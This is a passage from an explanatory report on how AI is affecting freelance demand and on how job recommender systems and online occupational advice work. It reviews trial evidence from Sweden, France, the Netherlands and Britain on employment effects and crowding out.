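Beginners also face a shortage of small projects. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, reports counts of Upwork projects by the data firm Vollna. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of the total in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell another 29.3 percent, while the number of all projects fell 19.1 percent. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, which newcomers typically use to build a reputation.

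### Larger projects for fewer people

The most recent study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), is more optimistic. It compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. All six researchers work at Upwork or at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and both companies benefit if the public believes that AI changes freelance work without destroying it. However, the researchers had access to both sets of data, which outsiders rarely get.

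For each of 63 kinds of work, the researchers divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means that people tend to do the task with ChatGPT instead of hiring someone. In 43 of the 63, the work either had a high ratio and lost share on Upwork or had a low ratio and gained share, which fits the idea that ChatGPT replaces freelancers. About half would fit by chance. Content writing was the clearest case, as its posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall over two years. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the platform.

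The study measures shares of posts, not their number, which can make demand look healthier than it is. Digital marketing's share rose from about 8.3 to 8.5 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But if all projects fell 19.1 percent over the same period, as Vollna's count suggests, digital marketing projects fell by about 17 percent. On the same assumption, mobile app development projects grew by about 14 percent.

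After adjusting for the kind of work and the month, Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were 52 percent higher for projects that involve AI than for other projects. On hourly contracts, freelancers on AI projects worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, at almost the same hourly rate. This is the closest evidence of more lasting work in the freelance data. But the study did not test whether AI caused the difference, and clients may bring their bigger projects to the freelancers who know AI best. The study also does not cover what happens after 90 days.

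Newcomers may also find it hard to win these projects. According to Huxiu, clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking. Upwork's own figures show 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but 13 percent less revenue per contract, so total spending on them rose by about 65 percent.

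Yiu and colleagues (2026), cited by Chin and colleagues, found that existing freelancers in exposed fields moved away from their old kind of work and bid for more valuable contracts, though skills specific to the old field limited how far they could move. These freelancers already knew how to find clients and had ratings to show them. A bookkeeper who joins a freelance platform after a layoff has to learn to freelance and change fields at the same time. No study here followed people in that position to see whether they ended up with steady work.

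## How do AI systems match job seekers to vacancies?

Job recommender systems score every vacancy for each job seeker and show the person the highest-scoring ones. Most learn from past clicks, applications or hires, so they tend to send people back to the kind of job they had before. That suits someone moving between similar jobs, but not someone whose occupation is shrinking. In a French experiment, people applied about twice as often when the system scored vacancies by how likely the person was to apply as when it scored them by how well they matched the person's stated criteria. The experiment was too small to show which method led to the most hires.

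### Four ways to score a vacancy

Consider a bookkeeper who has lost her job and wants a list of ten vacancies.

Collaborative filtering finds people who clicked on some of the same vacancies as the bookkeeper and recommends others they clicked on that she has not seen. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of this kind at the Swedish public employment service. The method needs only a record of clicks, with no description of her or the jobs. But she and the people with similar clicks have mostly clicked on bookkeeping jobs, so the system will suggest other work only after other bookkeepers have started looking at it.

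A second method compares what the job seeker says she wants and can do with what each vacancy requires and offers. The French public employment service uses a program like this, and Bied and colleagues built a simplified version with the same weights. Occupation and the skills of that occupation each count for about 33 percent of the score, location for 10 percent and pay for about 7 percent. Education, hours, experience and a few other criteria make up the rest. A distant, badly paid bookkeeping job could therefore score 0.66 out of 1, while a nearby, well-paid job in another field that uses none of her listed skills could score at most about 0.33. She can change the result by naming a different occupation, but she has to know which one to name. Strict criteria can also leave people without any matches. In June 2023 the French service's own formula, which excludes some vacancies outright,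 found no vacancies for 15 percent of job seekers and fewer than ten for 49 percent.

A third method predicts hiring from past hires. Bied and colleagues trained a neural network on people who had found work through the French service. For each person, the network was trained to score the vacancy that led to the hire above a sample of other vacancies. Its inputs were the person's skills, work history, location and past applications, and the vacancy's requirements, pay, text and number of applicants. In tests on later hires in a region with about 130,000 open vacancies, the job a person got was among the network's top 100 recommendations about 57 percent of the time.

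A neural network trained on past hires can suggest insurance claims jobs to a bookkeeper who has never considered them, because other bookkeepers have made that move. But most bookkeepers in the data were probably hired for bookkeeping jobs. If employers have since cut back on those jobs, the network will overrate them until it is trained on newer data. The data also include only people who found work, so the network has no examples of bookkeepers who applied for months without being hired.

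Language models can match people to jobs using the text of CVs and vacancies. One approach converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and ranks vacancies by how close they are to the CV. A slower approach uses the model to score each CV and vacancy together. Both use models trained on a large amount of general text, so they can handle a new vacancy or a person with no click history. They may also link experience of reconciling accounts to fraud investigation jobs. But a bookkeeper's CV most resembles a bookkeeping ad, so ranking by similarity also favors the old occupation. The text doesn't show how many people have applied or whether the employer would waive a listed requirement. Developers can train the model on past hires to correct for this, but the model then reproduces the bias in those hires.

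Large services also have to consider speed. In an average week of 2019, about 611,000 job seekers and 130,000 vacancies were active in the French region, which makes 79 billion possible pairs. One of the models that Bied and colleagues tried needed 10 seconds to produce one person's recommendations, so serving everyone would have taken about 70 days, compared with 12 hours for the neural network. A language model that reads every pair would be even slower, so a service would probably use it only to sort a short list from a faster method. Language models are also expensive to run. Holmes reported in *LinkedIn Swapped Out Some OpenAI Models to Keep Its Server Costs Flat* that LinkedIn had replaced some of its models to control spending.

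Employment services in Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland have tested tools that suggest occupations instead of vacancies. These tools address the problem of a shrinking occupation more directly, but job seekers still have to find a vacancy in a new occupation.

### What should the score measure?

Commercial job boards mostly predict clicks and applications, which are plentiful and quick to record, while economists have mostly studied systems that predict hires. None of these outcomes fully measures whether the job seeker ends up better off.

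Suppose the bookkeeper can apply for one of three jobs. Vacancy A would be worth 100 points to her, but her application has a 2 percent chance of success. B is worth 60 points with a 5 percent chance, and C is worth 20 with a 10 percent chance. A system that ranks by value recommends A, and one that ranks by chance of success recommends C. Her expected gain is the value multiplied by the chance, which is 2 points for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so she should apply for B.

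Suppose a job board shows each vacancy to 1,000 people like her. The application numbers below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Vacancy | Applications | Hires | Total gain to job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 120 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 60 |

A system that maximizes applications would favor A, and one that maximizes clicks would probably favor it even more strongly, since looking at an attractive job takes almost no effort. A system that maximizes hires would favor C, although job seekers gain most from B.

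Applying does have a cost, because it takes time and rejection is unpleasant. If each application costs the bookkeeper 1 point, a vacancy with a 2 percent chance has to be worth more than 50 points to justify applying, while one with a 10 percent chance needs to be worth only 10. Bied and colleagues built their model of job search on this reasoning. In the model, an application shows that a vacancy was worth applying for, but not by how much. The value of recommending a vacancy is the product of three things:

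value = chance of applying × chance that the application succeeds × average gain to those who apply

The two rankings differ as much in real data as in the invented example. Bied and colleagues ranked 18,873 transport and logistics vacancies both ways for about 60,000 job seekers. For the typical job seeker, the vacancy with the best predicted chance of a hire ranked 381st on stated criteria, and the vacancy that best fit those criteria ranked 3,093rd on the chance of a hire. The typical predicted chance of a hire was 6 percent for the vacancy with the best chance and 2 percent for the one that best fit the criteria.

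### Two French experiments

In March 2022, Bied and colleagues invited 102,314 registered job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region to view ten recommended vacancies, and 18,947 took part. Each person was randomly assigned a list based on stated criteria, predicted chance of a hire, or one of three mixtures of the two. The most successful mixture took a pool of promising vacancies, kept the half with the best predicted chance of a hire and sorted those by stated criteria. People clicked on 4.9 percent of its recommendations, compared with 4.2 percent for stated criteria alone, and rated its vacancies slightly higher. Its lead over lists based only on predicted chance of a hire could be due to chance, and the experiment led to only three hires.

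In the second experiment, in June 2023, 30,973 of the 150,000 people invited took part. It added a model that predicts applications and a combined model that predicts hires. The combined model also uses the predicted applications and the fit with each stated criterion. Compared with recommendations based on stated criteria, the application model raised the share of recommended vacancies that people applied for by 0.38 percentage points, and the combined model raised it by 0.29 points. Both models roughly doubled the share, but it stayed below 1 percent.

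There were again too few hires to compare the methods directly, so Bied and colleagues estimated each list's value to job seekers. They used the experiment's data to predict which vacancies people would apply for and which applications would succeed, then entered these predictions into their model. The last column below compares each method with the best possible ranking under that model.

| Ranking method | Chance of applying | Chance an application succeeds | Value, as share of the best possible |
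|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Predicted hires, standard machine learning | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Predicted hires, neural network | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Mixture of combined model and stated criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| Combined model | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |

The two methods that predict hires did about equally well despite using different software, while adding information about what people want made a large difference. This is good evidence that the choice of objective matters. The exact ranking of the methods is much less certain. At about one hire per 10,000 recommendations, the experiment would have produced only about 30 hires on which to base the estimates of which applications succeed. The benchmark also depends on the methods it evaluates. Only the combined model's score clearly predicted success,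 so the "best possible" ranking relies heavily on that score, and the combined model would be expected to come close to it.

The hires don't confirm the ranking. People found work through the combined model's lists no more often than through lists based on stated criteria. The mixture of the two did best, with about 1.5 hires per 10,000 recommendations compared with 0.4, but even that difference is only weakly significant.

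Bied and colleagues also found that ranking vacancies by the chance of a hire (the chance of applying multiplied by the chance of success) gave almost the same result as ranking them by value. The two rankings disagreed in the invented example because everyone placed the same value on any given job. In Bied and colleagues' model, tastes differ, and the few people who apply for an unattractive job are those who happen to like it. When applications are rare, the average gain to applicants is therefore nearly the same for every vacancy. This result depends on an assumption about how tastes vary, which the experiments could not test.

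The model assumes that job seekers know their chances of being hired, and people displaced by AI may not. A bookkeeper who doesn't realize that employers have stopped hiring bookkeepers will keep applying for those jobs, and a system that learns from applications will keep recommending them. The participants also differed from people displaced by AI. Those invited in 2022 had been unemployed for about 15 months on average, and about 16 percent wanted work in business support, the category closest to office work. Only about 3 percent wanted jobs in media, digital work, banking, insurance or real estate. Everyone in both experiments received recommendations, so neither can show whether recommendations are better than none.

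### When everyone sees the same vacancy

All the methods described so far rank vacancies for each person separately. If a system recommends the same vacancy to many people, more of them apply and each applicant's chance of getting the job falls, which is called congestion.

Suppose a bookkeeper and a payroll clerk are looking at two vacancies, and each employer will hire one suitable applicant, choosing at random if both are suitable. The table shows each person's chance of being suitable.

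| | Accounts job | Insurance job |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 60% | 50% |
| Payroll clerk | 50% | 10% |

The accounts job is the best option for both the bookkeeper and the clerk. If both apply for it, the bookkeeper's chance of getting it falls to 45 percent and the clerk's to 35 percent, for an average of 0.8 hires. If the system instead sends the bookkeeper to the insurance job, each has a 50 percent chance, which is better for both, and the average rises to one hire. But spreading people out carelessly can make things worse, because sending the clerk to the insurance job and the bookkeeper to the accounts job gives an average of only 0.7 hires.

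The simplest way to prevent crowding is to limit how many people see each vacancy and show everyone else their next-best option. The vacancies people see then depend on who comes first. A system can also lower a vacancy's score as applications build up, but this takes effect only after crowding has begun.

A more thorough method, optimal transport, chooses all the lists at once. It starts from a score for every pair of job seeker and vacancy and looks for the set of recommendations with the highest total score, while giving each person a fixed number of vacancies and recommending each vacancy to no more than a set number of people. In the example, with a limit of one person per vacancy, the method would choose a total score of 0.5 + 0.5 over 0.6 + 0.1. Some people will get a worse list than if their list had been chosen separately, and a limit that is too tight pushes people toward jobs they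 are unlikely to get.

Bied and colleagues deliberately left congestion out of their experiments, where it probably mattered little. At an application rate of 0.6 percent, a vacancy has to appear on about 170 people's lists to attract one application. But if a national service put that vacancy on 10,000 lists, it would attract about 60 applications. Congestion may be worse for people displaced by AI, because many workers with similar CVs could lose their jobs at about the same time and receive nearly identical recommendations.

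Spreading out applications also can't make up for a shortage of jobs. In the simple matching model described earlier, even perfect coordination added few hires when vacancies were scarce.

### Who runs these systems?

Half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, according to *A new dawn for public employment services*, an OECD working paper. Matching job seekers with vacancies is the most common use, though fewer than half may use AI for this, since the figure covers all uses. Several services have used such tools for a decade. Some also use AI to help employers write vacancies or to advise job seekers on their careers.

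Private job boards rely on recommender systems too. Indeed combines collaborative filtering with information about people and jobs, and LinkedIn predicts which jobs its users will save or apply for. Other tools are for employers, such as Hiring Assistant 2, an AI agent for recruiters that LinkedIn announced in October 2026.

OpenAI's planned jobs platform has attracted particular attention because the company also makes some of the software that may displace workers. *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025) announced that the platform would use AI to match employers with people who have AI skills. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Jobs Platform Will Connect AI-Literate Candidates to Employers*, language models would do the matching. A spokesperson said the platform could be ready by mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025). A bookkeeper without AI skills might have to learn them before the platform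 was much use to her, and OpenAI offers courses and certificates in these skills.

OpenAI does not appear to have launched the platform as of early December 2026. When OpenAI (2025) released its first certification courses in December 2025, it described the platform as "upcoming". In January 2026, Nayak (2026) told a congressional committee that the company planned to launch it "soon". But the section on workers in OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, does not mention it. It is unclear whether the company has delayed the platform or dropped it.

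## Do online recommendations and search advice raise employment?

Online recommendations and search advice usually raise employment only slightly. In large trials, lists of suitable vacancies or firms raised job finding or employment by about 1 percent or less, and a website offering general advice did not measurably raise employment. The best large-scale result comes from the Netherlands, where the public employment service told people in occupations with few vacancies which other occupations offered better job prospects. This raised their employment by about 5 percent after 18 months. Such services cost almost nothing per extra person, so even small gains can be worthwhile.

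### Recommended vacancies in Sweden

The most thorough test took place on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which carries almost every vacancy in the country. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a collaborative-filtering recommender system for the site. It showed users up to ten vacancies under the heading "Suggestions for you" and left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days, to avoid sending everyone to the same few employers.

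From April 2021 to March 2022, the economists randomly chose half of 1.9 million users to see recommendations and half of 605,000 vacancies to appear in them. The other users saw the ordinary site, so this trial, unlike the French experiments on ranking methods, could compare recommendations with none.

Users who saw the lists clicked on recommended vacancies 44 percent more often and applied for them 31 percent more often. They applied less often for other jobs, and their total number of applications did not measurably change. The economists linked employment records to about 245,000 users who had registered as unemployed at some point. Of those who saw no recommendations, 60.5 percent had some earnings in the months that followed. Recommendations raised that share by 0.4 percentage points, or one extra person in work for every 250 who saw them.

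The economists also looked at 59 million pairs of a job seeker and a recommended vacancy. Without a recommendation, the chance that the person ended up working at that workplace was about 4 in 10,000. A recommendation raised that chance by about 10 percent. Most of that gain came from people switching between similar vacancies, and the net gain after subtracting the jobs they gave up was 2 percent.

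In an undated abstract that appears to be more recent, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot report that employment rose by 0.6 percent and the chance of working at a recommended workplace rose by 5 percent. The employment estimate is only slightly lower than in 2023, but the workplace estimate halved, so the more detailed 2023 results are less certain than they seem.

The trial also tested whether people who got recommendations took jobs from others. Users who saw no recommendations applied equally often for vacancies the site recommended to other people and for similar vacancies it did not recommend. If the extra applicants were taking jobs from them, they should have had less success with the recommended vacancies. Their chance of working there was lower, but only by 1.5 percent.

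From November 2021, the economists also withheld recommendations for all vacancies in half of the local labor markets outside Stockholm. Vacancies that were not recommended got slightly fewer clicks and applications in markets where the site recommended others, but the difference could be due to chance. This comparison covers employers and doesn't measure whether other job seekers found less work. Recommended vacancies received only about 2 percent more applications, too few to crowd out many people, but a system that changed behavior more might do more harm.

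Firms with a larger share of recommended vacancies did not hire measurably more people. The trial was probably too small to detect such an effect, so it is unclear whether recommendations created jobs or only changed who got them.

### Emails about firms that are hiring

Many firms hire without advertising. The French public employment service runs a website, La Bonne Boîte (roughly "the right firm"), that uses past hiring records to predict which firms will soon hire in each occupation. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tested it with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. They emailed links to particular firms to about 500,000 of the job seekers and kept the rest as a control group.

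The researchers chose all the recommendations together to produce as many hires as possible, rather than simply sending each person the most promising firms. Their calculation accounted for each firm's predicted hiring, the difficulty of changing occupation and the fall in each applicant's chances as more people apply.

The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1 percent. An earlier draft, based on a larger sample, reported a 2 percent rise in job finding among women, so the estimate depends somewhat on which people and jobs the analysis includes.

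The emails changed little because few people acted on them. In a survey, about 7 percent of job seekers had applied to the recommended firms, but the emails accounted for only about 1 percentage point of that. About one in 143 of the extra applications led to a hire. At these rates, 10,000 recommendations would produce about 100 extra applications and less than one extra hire.

Applications to the recommended firms succeeded 2.7 times as often as applications to the average firm on the site would have. The researchers also varied how many job seekers they sent to each firm. An applicant's chance of success fell as a firm received more applications, but so few people followed the recommendations that the size of this effect is uncertain.

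General advice did no better. Another French website, Bob Emploi, suggested occupations and places to search and gave job-search tips. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues randomly encouraged some of 212,277 job seekers to use it. People who used the site adopted some of its tips and used the public employment service more, but the researchers detected no gain in employment over 18 months.

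Recommendations can also go to employers. In an experiment that the economist John Horton published in 2017, the freelance platform now called Upwork recommended suitable freelancers to some clients. Those with technical projects were 20 percent more likely to hire someone. This effect is much larger than that of recommended vacancies in any of the job seeker trials, perhaps because a client can hire a freelancer they like, whereas a job seeker still has to persuade an employer. But the experiment measured whether clients filled their projects, and some of the freelancers they hired might otherwise have found work with another client.

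### Suggesting another occupation

Advice on changing occupation is more relevant to people whose field is shrinking. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited 300 job seekers to a computer room in Edinburgh once a week for 12 weeks to search real vacancies. After three weeks, they offered half of the participants a different search page. Participants entered the occupation they wanted, and the page listed related ones and searched for vacancies in all of them. The related occupations were those that people often move to from the original one or that need similar skills.

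Participants with the new search page got 44 percent more job interviews. The gain came mainly from people who had been searching in few occupations, whose interviews doubled. Among them, the effect was strongest for those unemployed for more than 80 days. People who were already searching widely narrowed their search and did not get more interviews.

The trial found no sign that the new page helped people find jobs, but with 300 participants it could have detected only a very large effect. The extra interviews may also have been for jobs that participants were less likely to get.

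A later British trial with about 800 long-term unemployed people had more encouraging results. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) reports large gains in the chance of finding a stable job, particularly for people who had been out of work longest. In the working-paper version, the effects were statistically significant among people who had used the search page at least once.

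The Dutch trial is the closest to the situation of people displaced by AI, because it covered only occupations with poor prospects. In spring 2021, Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025, *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*) worked with the Dutch public employment service on a trial of 30,129 people who had recently registered as unemployed and were looking for work in 21 such occupations. The service sent 20,125 of them a message explaining that their chances in their chosen occupation were poor and suggesting others. The suggestions came from career moves that were common in millions of résumés, and the service kept only moves into occupations with better prospects. Almost 80 percent of recipients opened the message.

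The main results cover about 10,000 people without paid work whose occupations had long-term problems rather than a temporary pandemic slump. After 18 months, employment was 5.2 percent higher among those who got the message than in the control group. They also worked 6.0 percent more hours and earned 6.4 percent more. Earnings rose at least as much as employment, so people do not seem to have found work by accepting lower pay.

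The message probably worked because it told people something they did not know. In a survey before the trial, job seekers said they were willing to consider other occupations, but their guesses about where they had a good chance of finding work were hardly related to their actual chances. Among those who found work, people who got the message were less likely to be in their original occupation and more likely to be in a suggested one.

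The researchers in the Dutch trial estimated crowding out with a model of the labor market, because the trial did not measure it directly. In the model, for every three extra jobs found by people who got the message, other job seekers lose about one, because people who switch occupations compete with those already looking in the new one. Job seekers who stay in the old occupation gain, because they have fewer rivals.

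The results elsewhere are mixed. Belot and colleagues describe a Danish trial of similar advice that raised hours and earnings by 4 to 4.5 percent where few people received it, but not where many did. A Swiss trial with 1,250 people showed clear gains only for some groups, including people who left an occupation that suited their skills badly. A 2022 Dutch study suggests that forcing people to search more widely can make them slower to find work.

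### Encouraging people to search harder

Some job seekers may know where the jobs are but have little hope of getting one. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, tested whether such people need different advice. In October 2023, 52,465 French job seekers completed an online survey. The researchers used a formula based on earlier surveys to identify about 17,000 "pessimists", who probably underestimated their chances of finding work. They called the rest "optimists", although many had a realistic view.

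The survey then offered most people one of two messages. One suggested four other occupations, chosen because people who wanted the same job also listed them as interests or applied for them. The other, which went only to pessimists, said that half of all job seekers spend at least 10 hours a week searching and encouraged them to apply for better-paid jobs. It also told those who would accept less than the typical pay for their occupation and region what that pay was.

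Suggesting occupations to optimistic job seekers did not make them more likely to find a job within a year. Among those who already used the public job site, it raised applications for posted vacancies by 11 percent and applications in the suggested occupations by 21 percent. The extra applications came mostly from people who already thought they had a good chance in other occupations. A list of job titles seems to remind people of options they had considered, and may do little for someone who believes she can only be a bookkeeper.

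Both messages seem to have helped pessimists find work. In the control group, 40.7 percent found work within a year. The encouraging message raised that share by 2.2 percentage points and the suggested occupations raised it by 1.8 points, though the second effect is only weakly significant. The two effects are too close to tell which message worked better.

Crépon and colleagues argue that the encouraging message is still preferable because it worked as intended. Its recipients searched for almost an hour more a week and asked for 1.9 percent higher pay. Pessimists who received the occupation suggestions did not apply for more jobs in those occupations. They sent about 90 percent more unsolicited applications to firms, from a low starting point, and the jobs they found were less likely to be permanent.

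The evidence that the encouraging message helped is stronger than the evidence on why it did. After a year, it had raised job finding by 2.9 points among people who had been searching for less than 10 hours a week and by only 0.7 points among the rest, which fits the idea that it worked by making people search harder. But after six months the gain was smaller for the first group (0.2 points) than for the rest (1.4 points), and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

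Encouraging job seekers can also delay their return to work. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which people who were told what wages they could expect asked for higher pay and took longer to find work. The French message gave a wage figure only to people who were asking for less than the typical wage, which may have avoided this problem.

### The effects compared

The table shows the effects on everyone offered the help, including people who ignored it. For Sweden, it shows the effects on people who visited the job site.

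| Trial | Group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, recommended vacancies | Registered job seekers using the site | Any earnings in the following months | +0.7% (0.4 points); +0.6% in the newer abstract |
| France, La Bonne Boîte | People sent an email | Rate of finding short-term jobs | +1% |
| France, Bob Emploi | People invited to the site | Employment over 18 months | None detected |
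| Edinburgh, other occupations | People offered the new search page | Job interviews | +44% |
| Edinburgh, other occupations | People offered the new search page | Finding a job | None detected |
| Netherlands, other occupations | Unemployed people in occupations with long-term poor prospects | Employment after 18 months | +5.2% |
| France 2023, other occupations | Optimists | Finding a job within a year | None detected |
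| France 2023, other occupations | Pessimists | Finding a job within a year | +1.8 points (4%) |
| France 2023, encouragement | Pessimists | Finding a job within a year | +2.2 points (5%) |

The effect is larger among people who read the advice. About 63 percent of the French pessimists agreed to see their message. If the encouraging message had no effect on the others, it raised job finding among those who saw it by about 3.5 percentage points (2.2 / 0.63).

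Even the better results from online advice are smaller than those of Nevada's compulsory interviews, which raised employment by 4.2 percentage points in the first year. But the interviews cost about $201 a person, while the Edinburgh search page cost £20,000 to design and would cost almost nothing to extend to more people on an existing job site.

### Why the effects are small

Many people ignore the advice. The French emails about hiring firms persuaded only about one person in a hundred to apply. The Dutch message reached far more of its audience, which may be one reason it had a larger effect.

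Job seekers who follow a recommendation often apply for one job instead of another. In Sweden, people who saw recommendations sent 9 percent more applications to the vacancies on their lists and to similar ones that the site had held back. In the 2023 analysis, this would have raised employment at those workplaces by 3.1 percent if every application had been equally likely to succeed. But the added applications succeeded less often than the ones they replaced, which reduced the gain by about 1 percentage point. Congestion reduced it by less than 0.1 points more, leaving a gain of about 2 percent.

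An accurate recommender system also suggests jobs that people would have found anyway. Swedish users who never saw their recommendations still had a 3 percent chance of clicking on the top one that day, compared with about 0.001 percent for a random vacancy. The system was good at predicting what people wanted, but a recommendation doesn't help someone who would have clicked on the vacancy without it. Similarly, about six in seven of the people who applied to firms recommended by La Bonne Boîte would have done so without the email.

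None of these trials offered training, childcare or new vacancies, so they could do little for people who lacked those.

### Who gained most?

People with weak prospects generally gained more. In Sweden, recommendations helped less-educated and unemployed people most. In the British trial, gains were larger for people who had been out of work longer, and in France only pessimistic job seekers became more likely to find a job. In the Swedish employment data, about a quarter of job seekers had not finished high school, and personal care was the most commonly sought type of work. Displaced professionals with degrees and steady careers may therefore gain less than these averages suggest.

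People who searched narrowly gained most in the Edinburgh trial, whereas in Sweden the gains were larger for people who were already searching widely. This may be because the services differed. The Edinburgh page showed narrow searchers occupations they had not considered. The Swedish lists picked out a few promising vacancies, which is more useful to someone with a long list of options.

Advice to change occupation seems to help when the new occupation has many more vacancies than the old one. In the trial of La Bonne Boîte, applications succeeded 1.5 times as often in a person's own occupation as in neighboring ones, and 1.5 times as often in local markets with an above-average number of vacancies per job seeker as in other markets. Changing occupation to move from a weak market to a stronger one could therefore bring no gain, because the applicant's lack of experience would cancel out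 the better odds. The Dutch service avoided this by advising only people in occupations with very poor prospects and suggesting only occupations with good prospects. The suggestions in the 2023 French occupational message did not take vacancies into account, which may be why the message did not help optimists.

The choice of firm mattered more than the choice of occupation. Applications to firms with above-average predicted hiring on La Bonne Boîte succeeded 3.4 times as often as applications to the other firms. A list of local firms still hiring bookkeepers could help a laid-off bookkeeper more than a suggestion to look for work in insurance, as long as such firms exist and the same list doesn't go to every other bookkeeper.

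If no firms are hiring bookkeepers, the Dutch approach fits her better, but it might work less well than it did in 2021. Its suggestions are based on past job moves, and bookkeepers have probably moved mostly into other office jobs, where AI may be reducing hiring too. Checking the suggestions against current vacancies would remove those jobs but might leave few realistic options.

None of these trials tested advice from a language model. A chatbot could explain why an occupation would suit someone and help them apply. This might persuade more people to act than an email does, but congestion could then get worse.

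## Does helping some job seekers take jobs from others?

Suppose that employers in a small town will hire 30 of its 100 job seekers, no matter how much help the job seekers get. A job center picks 50 of them by lottery and coaches them. The coached people get 18 of the jobs and the others get 12. Researchers running an ordinary trial would compare the two groups' employment rates, 36 percent and 24 percent, and report that coaching raised employment by 12 percentage points. Yet 30 people found work, the same number as would have without coaching.

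The trial overstates the benefit of coaching because coaching harmed the comparison group. Without the program, 30 percent of each group would have found work, so the coached group gained 6 points and the uncoached group lost 6. Coaching all 100 people would not increase the number who find work. To detect the harm to the uncoached group, a researcher has to compare them with job seekers in similar towns that had no program.

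Economists have made this comparison in France, Sweden and Denmark and found crowding out each time. In the first months, losses among people who got no help made up between a third and four-fifths of the gap that would have been measured in an ordinary trial. In France and Sweden, the losses were concentrated where jobs were scarce.

### Do firms open more vacancies?

In the standard model of unemployment, helping some people search does no harm to the rest. Vacancies fill faster, so hiring becomes cheaper, and firms open more vacancies until there are as many per job seeker as before. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, explain why this may fail. In their model, firms hire until the output of one more worker just covers the cost of employing and recruiting that worker:

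aαn^(α−1) = w + c(r + s)/q(θ)

The left side is the extra output, where n is the share of the labor force that is employed and a measures productivity. On the right, w is the wage, c the cost of keeping a vacancy open, r the interest rate and s the separation rate. θ is market tightness, and q(θ) is the chance that a vacancy fills in a given period, which falls as tightness rises.

If α equals 1, every extra worker produces the same amount. The left side is then fixed, so tightness can't change and nobody is crowded out. If α is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the last, perhaps because the firm has a limited number of machines or managers. As employment rises, the left side falls, and firms keep hiring only if vacancies become easier to fill. That requires fewer vacancies per job seeker, so people who got no help take longer to find work.

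The table applies this to the earlier example, with a separation rate of 1.5 percent and a job-finding rate of 30 percent. Half of the people who lose their jobs get help that makes their search 20 percent more effective.

| | Job-finding rate with help | Job-finding rate without help | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 30% | 4.8% |
| Vacancies keep pace | 36% | 30% | 4.4% |
| Number of jobs is fixed | 33% | 27.5% | 4.8% |

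In both cases with a program, an ordinary trial would find that people who get help are 20 percent more likely to find work each month than people who don't, so the result wouldn't show whether the program lowers unemployment.

Crowding out should be worse when jobs are scarce, because vacancies already fill quickly, so faster matching gives firms little reason to create more. It should also be worse at first, because firms need time to notice that hiring has become easier.

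### Counseling for French graduates

The French experiment tested a program for people under 30 who had at least two years of higher education and had been unemployed or underemployed for six months or more. The government paid private agencies to give each participant a dedicated caseworker, weekly meetings and workshops. In half of the ten regions, the agency belonged to a temporary help firm. Each agency earned 25 percent of its fee when a participant enrolled, 40 percent when the participant found a job lasting at least six months, and the remaining 35 percent if the participant was still employed six months later.

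Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local labor markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery decided which area would offer counseling to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its eligible graduates. A second lottery picked which graduates would get the offer. The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. The table shows percentage-point differences in the share who, eight months later, had a permanent job or a contract of at least six months.

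| Group | Offered counseling, compared with others in the same area | Not offered, compared with areas without the program | Offered, compared with areas without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| Men | +3.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| Women | +1.9 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Weak labor markets | +6.6 | −7.7 | −1.1 |
| Other labor markets | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

The first column shows what an ordinary trial would have found. The last column shows the gain over having no program, and none of its figures is distinguishable from zero. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials, noted in a summary of the experiment that most evaluations of such programs compare people within the same communities. Nevada and Rhode Island also tested their compulsory interviews this way.

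The overall loss is only weakly significant, while the losses for men and in weak markets are clearer. The weak-market group consists of people in areas with above-average unemployment who entered the experiment between April and July 2008, and so were looking for work as the recession hit. Losses were not significant in those areas in better times, or in areas with lower unemployment during the recession, which fits the theory. Crépon and colleagues did not expect the difference between men and women and could not explain it.

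The theory also predicts larger losses for graduates who compete mainly with other eligible graduates, as would-be teachers do, than for those who compete with everyone. The prediction held for fixed-term contracts, where the loss was 4.0 points in graduate-heavy occupations and 1.3 points overall. It did not hold for stable jobs as a whole, so the evidence is mixed.

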